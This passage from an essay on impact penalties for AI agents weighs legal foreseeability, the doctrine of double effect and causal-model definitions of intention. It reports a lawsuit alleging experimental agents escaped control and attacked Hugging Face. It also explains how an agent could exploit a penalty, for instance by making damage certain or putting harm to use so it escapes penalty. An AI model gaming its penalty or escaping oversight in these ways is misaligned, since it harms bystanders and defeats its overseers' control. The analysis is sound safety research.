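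Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from the developer's own "abstraction choices". Developers use large neural networks because they perform better than simpler models that people can inspect. They also specify a reward and let the system find its own strategy, though they could have written rules for each decision. Because they chose performance over predictability, they should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence. Abungu concludes that courts should treat any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owed a duty. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

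One objection is that developers don't choose opacity, because it is inherent in the technology. Abungu thinks this is only partly right, and suggests decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow networks as more transparent options. None of these could do most of what current agents do, so the choice is often between an opaque agent and no agent. But a company can still choose not to release an agent, and if it releases one it can't predict, it has accepted the risk on behalf of other people.

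The proposal is a reasonable way to decide who bears a loss, but it would not help an agent decide what to do. If every injury from misalignment is foreseeable as a category, then such injuries are foreseeable under every plan, and the agent still needs a forecast of what each plan would do. The rule gives the developer a reason to build a better penalty but does not specify what the penalty should count.

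Rane's paradox is that an AI system's creators are best placed to foresee its harmful behaviour but currently have the least incentive to investigate it. This is the soil survey problem with a company in place of the agent. Rane wants regulators to require testing before a system reaches consumers and to make companies disclose the results. Courts could then base responsibility on how each party had acted on what it knew. Required testing might help with agents too. A designer could require an agent to complete certain checks before acting, so that it could not reduce its penalty by skipping them.

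A current lawsuit concerns both the unpredictability of AI agents and a company's alleged failure to monitor them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

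The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case may not settle how foreseeability applies in negligence. The state alleges both that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and that the attack was foreseeable. These allegations are consistent if OpenAI should have foreseen a kind of harm, such as agents breaking out and attacking someone, but not the particular target or method. The argument resembles the one behind section 29, since the risk of a breakout is what would make lax testing careless.

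According to The Straits Times in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab". This is a weak answer on foreseeability, because each lab can expect a problem that every lab has. It might better show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but Abungu points out that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's customary practice inadequate.

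## Fifth view: separate what is intended from what is only foreseen

On the fifth view, an impact penalty should exempt the effects that a plan is meant to produce and count the others. A forecast cannot separate the family's new home from the neighbour's loss of his, since anyone could predict both. But the principal ordered the house so that the family could live in it, and the neighbour's loss was no part of that purpose. Moral philosophers and criminal courts have long distinguished what a person aims at from what she merely expects to follow.

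### Double effect

Philosophical work on this distinction mostly concerns when a person may cause serious harm, and usually starts with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had argued that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, such as saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender may strike if he intends only the first. He added that the defender acts unlawfully if he uses more force than he needs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

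Later Catholic writers turned this into the doctrine of double effect. In a version published by Joseph Mangan in 1949, a person may do something that has a good effect and a bad one if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

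A case from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) shows how the conditions work. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. Making a medicine is harmless in itself, so the first condition holds. The staff want to cure the five and have no use for the sixth patient's death, so the second holds too. The gas would work as well if his room were empty, which satisfies the third condition, and saving five lives while losing one plausibly satisfies the fourth. Double effect therefore seems to allow the hospital to make the gas. If the staff instead had to kill him and make a serum from his body, the numbers would be the same, but his death would be a means of saving the five, and the third condition would forbid killing him.

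A person intends her means as well as her ends, even when she regrets the means. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who defended double effect, insisted on this against priests who tried to excuse killing the innocent. First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect* quotes her calling it "nonsense" to deny intending one's chosen means. In Jeremy Bentham's terms, which Foot borrows, people have a direct intention towards their ends and means, and an oblique intention towards the other consequences they foresee.

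### Three marks of an intention

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans and describes three things they do. They set problems for the planner to solve, they rule out conflicting plans, and they guide adjustments along the way. His example has two bombers who both want to win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school. He knows that the explosion will kill the children, and has worried about it, but thinks that destroying the plant is worth the cost. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, sets out how the three marks apply to the children's deaths:

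| Mark | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Sets problems | Works out when to attack and which bombs will kill the children | Works out only how to destroy the plant |
| Rules out conflicting plans | Won't move troops if that would make the enemy evacuate the school | Has no such reason to keep the troops where they are |
| Guides adjustment | Follows the children if they move to another school | Flies on to the plant |

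Strategic Bomber is just as certain that the children will die, but their deaths don't help his plan. Foot makes a similar point about the driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five men on the track and towards one. If the one man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not get out and kill him with a crowbar. But a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a murderous mob has to make sure that the man dies.

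Bratman says that Strategic Bomber doesn't intend to kill the children, although he kills them intentionally, in the sense that he does it knowingly. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a passage in which Bratman adds that one can accept this psychological distinction without giving it so much moral weight. The designer of an impact penalty could therefore use the distinction to sort effects even if double effect were a poor guide to right and wrong.

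### Sidgwick's wider definition

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, rejected this distinction for exact moral or legal discussion. He thought people should count as intended all the consequences that someone foresees as certain or probable, because nobody can escape responsibility for a harm he foresaw by saying that he didn't want it. According to *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019), Anscombe thought that a bad account of intention had helped to make moral philosophy since Sidgwick consequentialist, meaning that it judged acts by their results.

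Sidgwick was right that people are responsible for the consequences they foresee, but there is still a distinction between intending a consequence and only foreseeing it. Foot describes merchants who sold oil for cooking although they knew it was poisonous. She imagines unemployed gravediggers selling the same oil to create orders for graves. The merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan, while the gravediggers needed people to die. Both groups are murderers in law and in morality. A defender of double effect can agree that they are equally wicked, because earning a living doesn't justify causing these deaths, whether they are intended or only foreseen.

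A better argument for Sidgwick's definition is that someone who weighs a side effect and goes ahead has decided on the whole package, so she seems to intend all of it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, accepts the first half of this argument. He imagines a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. If the father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving his child at school as a mere prediction, he hasn't fully settled what to do, because a rational decision includes the bad side effects.

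But Rozeboom argues that an intention covers less than a decision. To consider an option, a person has to give it an end. An employee might think about asking for the Fourth of July off to watch her son march in a parade. She may realise that the request will also distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and be glad of it, but that isn't her end in asking. While she deliberates, she already has a conditional intention to ask, for the sake of the parade, if she decides to. Her decision then covers the other consequences without making them part of what she intends.

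This seems a good answer. It also matters for the penalty. On Sidgwick's definition, the principal would intend both the family's occupancy and any damage to the neighbour that she foresaw, so the fifth view would be no improvement on the fourth.

### What criminal law counts as intended

Criminal law uses both the narrow and the wide sense of intention. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adapted, separates purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, roughly matches purpose to direct intention and knowledge to oblique intention.

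He illustrates oblique intention with an example from the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Under the Model Penal Code, he would destroy the aircraft purposely and kill the passengers knowingly. English law can treat him as a murderer who intended the deaths. Under the jury direction from *R v Woollin*, the jury may infer that intention only if it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of what he did and that he realised this.

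If the bomb has only an even chance of exploding, though, the deaths are not virtually certain when he plants it. In 1993 the Law Commission dealt with this by asking what the defendant knew would happen if he achieved his purpose. The relevant probability is then the chance that the passengers die given that the bomb destroys the aircraft, which is close to 1. Direct intention has no probability threshold, so an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target.

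Lawyers have also had to exclude some near-certain results from what counts as intended. For example, a father might throw his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grave injuries but that the fire would kill the child. The legal scholar Smith proposed that a person should not count as obliquely intending a result when his purpose is to avoid it.

The law often groups near-certain side effects with intended ones because it is deciding whom to punish for a harm. If an impact penalty used the same wide definition to exempt intended effects, an agent could gain by making damage certain. For example, if digging the foundations has a 0.9 chance of cracking the neighbour's plaster, a change of size 1, the agent expects to lose 0.9 points. If it digs a little deeper and makes the crack certain, the crack counts as obliquely intended and is exempt, so the agent loses nothing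 for it.

A designer should therefore exempt only effects the AI brings about with what the Model Penal Code calls purpose, and penalise those it brings about with knowledge alone. Ashton expects direct intention (purpose) to be harder to establish in an algorithm than oblique intention (knowledge), because a court can establish oblique intention without identifying the algorithm's aim. To apply the exemption, the designer has to identify that aim.

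### What the distinction offers a penalty

Suppose that the penalty measures change against the world in which the agent never acted, exempts ends and means, and counts by-products. Whose intentions should count is a separate question, so suppose for now that the ends are the principal's and that the means are whatever the agent's plan uses to reach them. Nobody has to list what people value, because whether a plan depends on an effect is a matter of how the plan works. The results are as follows:

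| Change | Place in the plan | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The family lives in the house | End | No (right) |
| A vase taken off the conveyor belt stays whole | End | No (right) |
| A deflected asteroid spares everyone on Earth | End | No (right) |
| Eggs break for an omelette | Means | No (right) |
| Wind from a door left open breaks a vase | By-product | Yes (right) |
| The badly built house collapses on the family | By-product | Yes (right) |
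| Replicating paint kills bystanders | By-product | Yes (right) |
| A parent finds work because the family has a house | By-product | Yes (wrong) |
| Owners are surprised that their cars are pink | By-product | Yes (wrong) |
| The neighbour's walls come down to supply timber | Means | No (wrong) |

The rule gets both the vase and the asteroid right, unlike the proximate-cause rule. It also encourages the right kind of offsetting. The agent closes the front door behind it, because the broken vase would be a by-product, but it does not put the other vase back on the belt.

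The parent's job is a problem because side effects can be welcome. The principal may be delighted about the job, as the employee is about her distracted supervisor, but she did not order the house for that reason, so the agent would still gain by preventing that side effect. The principal could state a broader end, such as improving the family's position in life, which would probably cover the job. But then the designer would have to decide what else that end covered.

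The neighbour's walls are a more serious problem. One might say that the agent uses only the timber and that the neighbour's loss is a by-product, but philosophers have had great difficulty saying when two effects are too close together to separate in this way. If the loss does count as part of the means, the rule exempts it. Double effect would do the opposite, since it is stricter about harms that people use as means. The two approaches can be compared with separate weights:

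score = R − λₘ · hₘ − λₛ · hₛ

Here R is the reward, hₘ is the harm that the plan uses as a means, and hₛ is the harm that it causes as a by-product. The traditional Catholic version forbids killing an innocent person as a means, however large the reward. In less strict versions, such as the philosopher Warren Quinn's, λₘ is higher than λₛ, so harm to people whom the agent uses for its purpose needs more benefit to justify it than by-product harm does. A penalty that exempts harm used as a means sets λₘ to zero.

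Suppose that each bomber earns 20 points for weakening the enemy, that the children's deaths count as an impact of 15, and that the penalty weights are 1 for side effects (λₛ) and 2 for means (λₘ). Strategic Bomber then scores 5 and Terror Bomber scores −10. If the penalty exempted means, Terror Bomber would score 20 and rank above Strategic Bomber, even though he intends the children's deaths.

The exemption would also give an agent a reason to find a use for the damage it causes. If the agent's truck is going to leak diesel over the neighbour's garden, the agent could plan to bring deliveries across the bare ground where the plants had died. The ruined garden would then count as a means to its goal, and the agent would no longer lose points for it.

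These problems go away if the designer exempts only ends and penalises both means and by-products. The agent then scores 9 if it buys timber and 5 if it strips the neighbour's house. It still makes the omelette, because the reward of 50 is much larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty no longer uses double effect's distinction between means and by-products, so the designer has to identify only the ends. Locking the family out would again tie at 9, unless the designer also rewarded the agent for the family living there.

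### Side effects still have to be proportionate

Double effect permits only some harmful side effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that it permits all of them as a common misreading. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain, because that relief doesn't justify causing her patient's death. Many defenders of the doctrine also require people to look for less harmful ways of achieving the same good. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm.

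An impact penalty already has counterparts to both requirements, since the reward has to outweigh the impact and the agent will take a detour to spare a vase. Suppose Strategic Bomber could attack at night, when the school is empty, but would be more likely to miss, so the expected reward falls from 20 to 14. The daytime raid scores 20 − 15 = 5 and the night raid scores 14, so the agent would choose the night raid even though the daytime raid might pass a simple test of proportionality.

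Proportionality compares how good one effect is with how bad the other is, while a value-free penalty measures only the size of a change. Critics of double effect complain that its fourth condition is vague, and that once someone spells out which harms are justified for which benefits, those principles alone decide which acts are permissible. A designer choosing λ and a measure of distance faces much the same problem.

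Foot concluded that intention plays only a secondary role in these cases and that the distinction between injuring people and failing to help them matters more. She compared the hospital gas with a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs a large dose or five who each need a fifth as much. In both cases, the one patient's death is a foreseen side effect of saving five. Yet she thought the hospital should give the drug to the five but should not make the gas.

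An inaction baseline makes a similar distinction. If the hospital did nothing with the drug, all six patients would die, so giving it to the five adds no death. In the gas case, the sixth patient would live if the hospital did nothing, so making the gas adds one death. If each life counts as 1 and the five recoveries are exempt from the penalty because they are the goal, giving out the drug scores 5 and making the gas scores 5 − λ. With λ above 5, the agent gives out the drug and refuses to make the gas, as Foot would want.

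But the same agent would refuse to steer the runaway tram away from the five men, because under the inaction baseline their deaths would have happened anyway. Foot thinks the driver should steer, because he will injure somebody whatever he does and ought to injure as few people as possible.

### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

McMahan (2009) estimates in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that double effect has become a minority position among moral philosophers. As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he saw submissions that dismissed it in a footnote. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, neither of whom is a consequentialist, made some of the most influential arguments against it.

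Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. She argues that it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the facility or the children. He should be thinking about the war and the people who will die. The philosopher Holton sums up the objection by saying that someone deciding whether an action is permissible should consider the action and its consequences rather than her own intentions.

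Scanlon develops the argument in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. In one of his examples, a dying patient in great pain wants the only drug that will relieve it, although the drug will also kill him. A doctor who dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of his death has a serious moral fault, but it would be absurd to make the patient wait until a doctor with better intentions came on duty.

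Scanlon thinks people misunderstand the role of intention because moral principles have two uses. Before someone acts, a principle identifies the facts that count for and against the action. Afterwards, people can use the same principle to criticise how she decided. If a man breaks a promise to make money, a critic may say that he was wrong to put his own profit first, but the act was wrong because it broke a promise. Similarly, Scanlon thinks terror bombing is wrong because the civilians are not a military target, so the special permission to use deadly force in war does not apply. The bomber's intention shows how his reasoning went wrong but does not make the bombing impermissible.

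McMahan replies that a pilot who has already decided to spread terror can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and that the answer is no, even if another pilot could permissibly drop them to destroy the facility. McMahan also argues that non-consequentialists already let some facts about the agent affect what is permissible. He imagines a man who could save a stranger from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of his own bones. The man may refuse. He then realises that the murderer might damage the stranger's organs, which could save several other people, so he shoots the stranger in the head himself. The stranger would have died at the same time anyway, yet the shooting still seems wrong. If it matters that the man killed the stranger instead of letting him die, it is harder to dismiss intention because it is only a fact about the agent.

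This shows that one argument against double effect may prove too much, but it doesn't establish that intention matters. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) reviews several other replies and concludes that the critique succeeds only against an absolute version of the doctrine, a version that none of the critics it considers defends. Scanlon also allows for exceptions. For example, if someone describes his campaign strategy to a friend who secretly intends to run for the same office, it is wrong for her to let him go on. Scanlon thinks that even in this case the basic wrong is that she lets him continue under a false impression.

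### Judging an agent and shaping its behaviour

The designer of an impact penalty is trying to influence what an agent does, so much of this dispute doesn't affect her. McMahan describes a commander in a similar position, who needs to destroy a military facility. The importance of doing so justifies the unavoidable destruction of the children's hospital beside it. One available pilot has the right intentions but would probably be shot down or miss. The other would almost certainly hit the target, but he wants to destroy the hospital to cause terror. McMahan thinks the second pilot would be acting impermissibly, but that the commander may still send him because the success of the mission matters more. So even McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, allows someone who directs others to care mainly about results.

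However, the commander is sending one pilot on one mission, while a designer has to think about how an agent will behave in many situations. Bratman's marks help predict that behavior. If the children move to another school, Strategic Bomber destroys the plant and the children survive, whereas Terror Bomber goes looking for them. Unlike an agent that needs the harm, one that causes it only as a by-product has no reason to resist an easy way of avoiding it. Two agents that cause identical damage today may therefore behave very differently once someone tries to protect the victims.

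The designer should not infer too much from one case. Di Nucci points out that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option, and Bratman allows for this. A harm can be a by-product of an agent's plan just because the agent had no use for it on that occasion. The designer would also need to know what the agent does when harming people would help it achieve its goal.

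Thomson's objection does count against an exemption based on the agent's own intentions. The agent would have to examine its own aims to calculate its penalty, and it might lower the penalty by adopting a different aim while doing the same damage. If the exemption depends on the principal's purpose, the agent has to investigate what she wanted, which is a fact about the world. It can't change that fact by revising its own aims, although it might still gain by persuading her to want something else.

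## Intention defined in causal models

A program can apply the fifth view only if someone defines intention in terms it can calculate. Computer scientists have sought such a definition since Bratman published his account of intention in 1987, and according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) they still haven't agreed on one. According to the same paper, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems.

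### A filling without the pain

Early definitions of intention used formal logic and ran into what logicians call the problem of side effects. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and expects the filling to hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. A logic wrongly implies that she does if it contains the rule that anyone who intends one thing also intends whatever they believe will come with it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still lists avoiding this result among the requirements for a theory of intention. It gives the example of someone who takes food from a fridge without intending that the next person find it gone.

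*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines an intention as a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until she achieves it, learns that it is impossible or no longer has a reason for it. For example, a dental patient who intends to get a filling will make another appointment if the dentist cancels. She isn't committed to the pain in the same way, so if an anaesthetic prevents it, she won't look for another way to feel pain.

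This works because she can change her mind about whether fillings hurt. If she could never give up that belief, she would expect the pain for exactly as long as she was committed to the filling, and persistence alone would not separate the filling from the pain. An agent with a very accurate model of the world may have a similar problem, since it will be certain about many of its side effects. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a more recent theory of intention still has this problem, and that someone can intend one of two things without intending the other, even if she knows they always occur together.

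### Testing for means

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) added a separate test for means. Its program checks an action against a version of double effect much like Mangan's, using a theorem prover, which derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement about the people and things involved in the bad effect, then tries to derive the good effect from what remains.

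In Foot's hospital example, the gas would still cure the five patients without the sixth, but the staff could not make the serum, which comes from his body. His death therefore counts as a means only if the staff make the serum. The neighbour's walls are also a means, because the agent that strips them would have no timber without them.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test is less intuitive when both effects involve the same object. Suppose the agent cracks a wall of the new house while building it. Deleting the wall and the house also deletes the family's home, so the program would class the crack as a means of housing the family.

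A larger limitation is that intention is a primitive in this logic, so someone has to tell the program what the agent intends. A robot's designer can write "the robot intends to save the five" among the facts, but a learned agent doesn't come with such a statement.

### Calculating intentions from what an agent values

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, derive an agent's intentions from a causal model, the probabilities the agent assigns, and a utility function, which gives a number for how much the agent values each possible outcome. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. As a first approximation, they say that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have taken the action had the action made no difference to that outcome.

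This approximation fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, and he gains from each death. He would still plant it if one of them were certain to die anyway, because he would gain from the other's death. So the approximation implies that he intended neither death. Their definition therefore allows the test to fix several outcomes at once. If both people were certain to die anyway, Louis would gain nothing from the bomb, so he intends both deaths.

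Which outcomes count as intended also depends on what else the agent could have done. A man assigns a value of 5 to earning $1,000, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and −1 to working. He takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, worth 7 in total, over one that pays the same and pleases his parents, worth 6. Compared with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with the other job he intended only to impress her, since he would have earned the money anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, which they call the reference set.

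Choosing the alternative used to define intention is much like choosing a baseline. Suppose an agent builds a family's house from the neighbour's walls. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent intends to house the family. If the alternative is building from bought timber, the family is housed either way, so the agent intends only to save the price of the timber. A designer who wants to exempt the family's occupancy from the penalty should therefore use inaction as the alternative.

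So far the calculation identifies only which variables the agent meant to affect, such as whether a patient survives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the intended outcome to be the best one the agent thinks possible. If a surgeon operates on a dying patient and he dies, she meant to affect his survival but did not intend his death, because survival would have been better.

### What a court would count

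Ashton wanted a definition of intent close enough to the law for a court to accept. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it has a choice, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause the result, and aims at it. Foresight depends on the agent's own beliefs, so a man who plants a dud bomb the police sold him can still be guilty of an attempt because he thought it might explode.

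The law, like Anscombe, counts means as intended even when the person acting does not want them. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official.

Ashton's clause about aims seems too broad. Courts often can't establish what someone wanted, so he also accepts the person's choice as evidence. An agent counts as aiming at a result if some alternative action would have been less likely to cause it. But the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance could have left the bomb at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely. By this clause he aimed at their deaths, although Ashton uses the same case to illustrate a result that the bomber did not aim at. In an impact penalty, the clause would exempt every effect that the agent foresaw and could have made less likely, including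 the neighbour's loss. A designer would have to drop the clause and keep only the requirement that the agent really aimed at the result, and someone would again have to supply the aim.

In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) found that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation correctly classifies the bomber as intending the payout and not the deaths. He then added a rule for oblique intention, which their account leaves out. He also objected that an intended outcome need not be the best possible one, because people often act for a result that is good enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had seen a related difficulty with lottery tickets. It would be odd to say that someone who buys a ticket intends to win $5,000,000, and she might be happy with any prize over $10,000.

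### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, kept most of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation but dropped the requirement that the outcome be the best possible. They ask what would happen if the agent could have the outcome without the action. An agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In symbols:

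EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as it would be under π)

EU is expected utility. π is the agent's policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, and π′ is an alternative from the reference set. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. On the right-hand side, the agent follows π′, but everything in Y turns out as it would have under π.

In their main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100 and losing the garage costs him 20. Burning it is then worth 80 to Bob, and not burning it is worth 0.

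| What is guaranteed | Burning is worth | Not burning is worth | Did Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance payment | 80 | 100 | Yes |
| The loss of the neighbour's car | 80 | 0 | No |
| The loss of the garage | 80 | 80 | Yes |

Bob intended to get the payment, because he would rather keep his garage if he were sure of being paid anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed. He intended to destroy the garage as a means to the payment, although he would rather have had the money and kept the garage. If the garage were going to burn down anyway, he would lose 20 and collect 100 without lighting the match, which is just as good as lighting it.

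If Bob regrets losing the car as much as he would regret losing 5, burning is worth 75, and not burning, with the car destroyed anyway, is worth −5. He would still choose to burn, so he still did not intend to destroy the car.

Ward and colleagues also require Y to be subset-minimal, which means that no smaller part of Y satisfies the inequality alone. Without this condition, the loss of the car would count as intended, because guaranteeing both the payment and the loss of the car also raises the value of not burning to 100, so the pair satisfies the inequality. The payment satisfies it alone, so the pair is not minimal and the loss of the car does not count as intended.

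The condition still allows for more than one motive. Suppose Bob hates his neighbour and values the car's destruction at 30, so that burning is worth 110. Not burning is worth 100 if the payment is guaranteed and 30 if the car's destruction is guaranteed, so neither guarantee alone would make him stop. Guaranteeing both would, because not burning is then worth 130. The pair is therefore minimal, and Bob intended both. If he values the car's destruction at only 10, burning is worth 90 and guaranteeing the payment is enough to make him stop. The car's destruction is then a bonus, like the supervisor's distraction in Rozeboom's parade example.

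Ward and colleagues' definition also guarantees an outcome only in particular circumstances. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns reward when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns a high reward whatever the algorithm recommends. Since this is the best possible outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when she is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the algorithm intends her to watch only when its choice of programme affects whether she does.

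*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the test as part of a definition of deception, which excludes cases where an AI system misleads someone by accident.

### Intended outcomes are caused outcomes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own causal model. "Actual cause" is Halpern's term for a cause that passes a refined but-for test. In his standard example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy's throw is an actual cause because the bottle would have survived if she had not thrown and Billy had still not thrown. The theorem implies that an agent can't intend something it believes it cannot affect.

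The words "in its own causal model" matter. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man on his way to kill his uncle becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew caused the death he wanted but did not intend to cause it that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

This definition is useful for an impact penalty because it keeps accidents out of the exemption for intended effects. If a badly built house collapses and the agent's model didn't include that possibility, the agent did not intend the collapse, so the penalty can count it. A penalty limited to foreseeable effects might leave it out.

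But an agent can cause an outcome without intending it, and a backup can make the intention test fail completely. In the earlier case of two agents that back each other up, the reward is 10 whether or not the first agent acts. If inaction is the only alternative in the reference set, it is as good as acting even with no outcomes guaranteed, so the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test is empty. By this test, the first agent intends nothing, not even the house. To avoid this, the designer would have to compare the first agent's plan with a world in which both agents are idle.

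### When an end drops out

Minimality can also exclude something the agent wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who values good grades and a job at 10 each, and studying at −1. Good grades will get her the job, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to make not studying the better choice, so the definition implies that she intended to get the grades but not the job. Ward and colleagues' definition keeps the minimality condition and gives the same result.

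The same thing can happen to the family's home. Suppose the principal values a finished house at 3, perhaps because the empty plot is ugly, and values the family's living there at 10. Building costs her 2, so the project is worth 11. If the house were guaranteed, the family would move in too, so inaction would be worth 13. Guaranteeing only that the family has a home would make inaction worth 10, less than the project's 11. The family's home therefore drops out of the intended outcomes, and the penalty would count it, although it was the main reason for building.

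To fix this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades themselves. The definition then counts both the grades and the job as intended. A similar variable for the tidy plot would restore the family's home to the intended outcomes. This works, but the result then depends on which variables the modeller includes.

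The calculation also requires the principal to put a value on the family living in a house that nobody has built. Ashton made the same objection about the aircraft bomber, because a utility function has to cover the impossible case in which the insurer pays although nothing exploded. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test that avoids such cases, which says that an agent intends the effects without which she would consider the action a failure. The principal would consider the project a failure if the house stood empty, but not if the parent didn't find a job. This test seems closer to how people usually judge intentions, but someone has to decide what would count as failure, because a utility function doesn't set a threshold between success and failure.

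### Reading possible intentions from a graph

A designer can rule out many intentions without assigning any numbers. A causal diagram shows each variable in the model as a point, with an arrow to each variable that it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Bob's decision leads to the fire, the fire to the insurance payment, and the payment to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to the car, but unless Bob cares about the car, no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so its loss cannot be intentional whatever numbers the designer chooses.

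A path shows only that an intention is possible. Ward and colleagues prove that for any graph with such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some choice of numbers, but it may not under others. The graph is still useful because it shortens the search for intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this search is intractable in general, since a program has to go through sets of outcomes. They expect it to be manageable in practice, because few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility.

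The same paths identify instrumental control incentives, which path-specific objectives are designed to remove. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if being able to set that variable separately from the other effects of its decision would affect its utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defined an earlier version, called a control incentive. To prove that every such path can produce an incentive, *Agent Incentives* uses a very simple model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's utility equals its decision.

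An incentive concerns what the best policies could gain or lose through a variable, while an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy. Both require the same causal path, so a designer who removes that path removes both.

In the house example, a path runs from the agent's decision through the neighbour's walls, the timber and the finished house to the reward. The agent may therefore intend to take down the walls. No such path runs through the diesel in the neighbour's garden, so the agent can't intend to spill it.

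Adding an impact penalty to the agent's utility adds arrows in the graph to that utility from every variable the penalty measures, including the family's occupancy. In the original example, the agent scored 9 for building the house and locking the door, and 5 for building it and leaving the door open. If the family were certain to stay out anyway, leaving the door open would also score 9. By Ward and colleagues' test, the penalised agent therefore intends to keep the family out, so an exemption for whatever it intends would cover the lockout.

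The designer should therefore work out the intended effects before subtracting the penalty. The graph also has to include what the principal wanted the house for, not just the reward as written. If the reward counts only the finished house, no path to it runs through the family's occupancy, so their moving in can't be an intended effect.

### From intended outcomes to side effects

These definitions identify what an agent intended. In his 2022 work on side effects, Ashton set out a procedure for identifying the rest:

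1. List all the outcomes that the policy is intended to produce.
2. Add the intermediate outcomes that they require.
3. Call every other change that causally depends on the policy a side effect.

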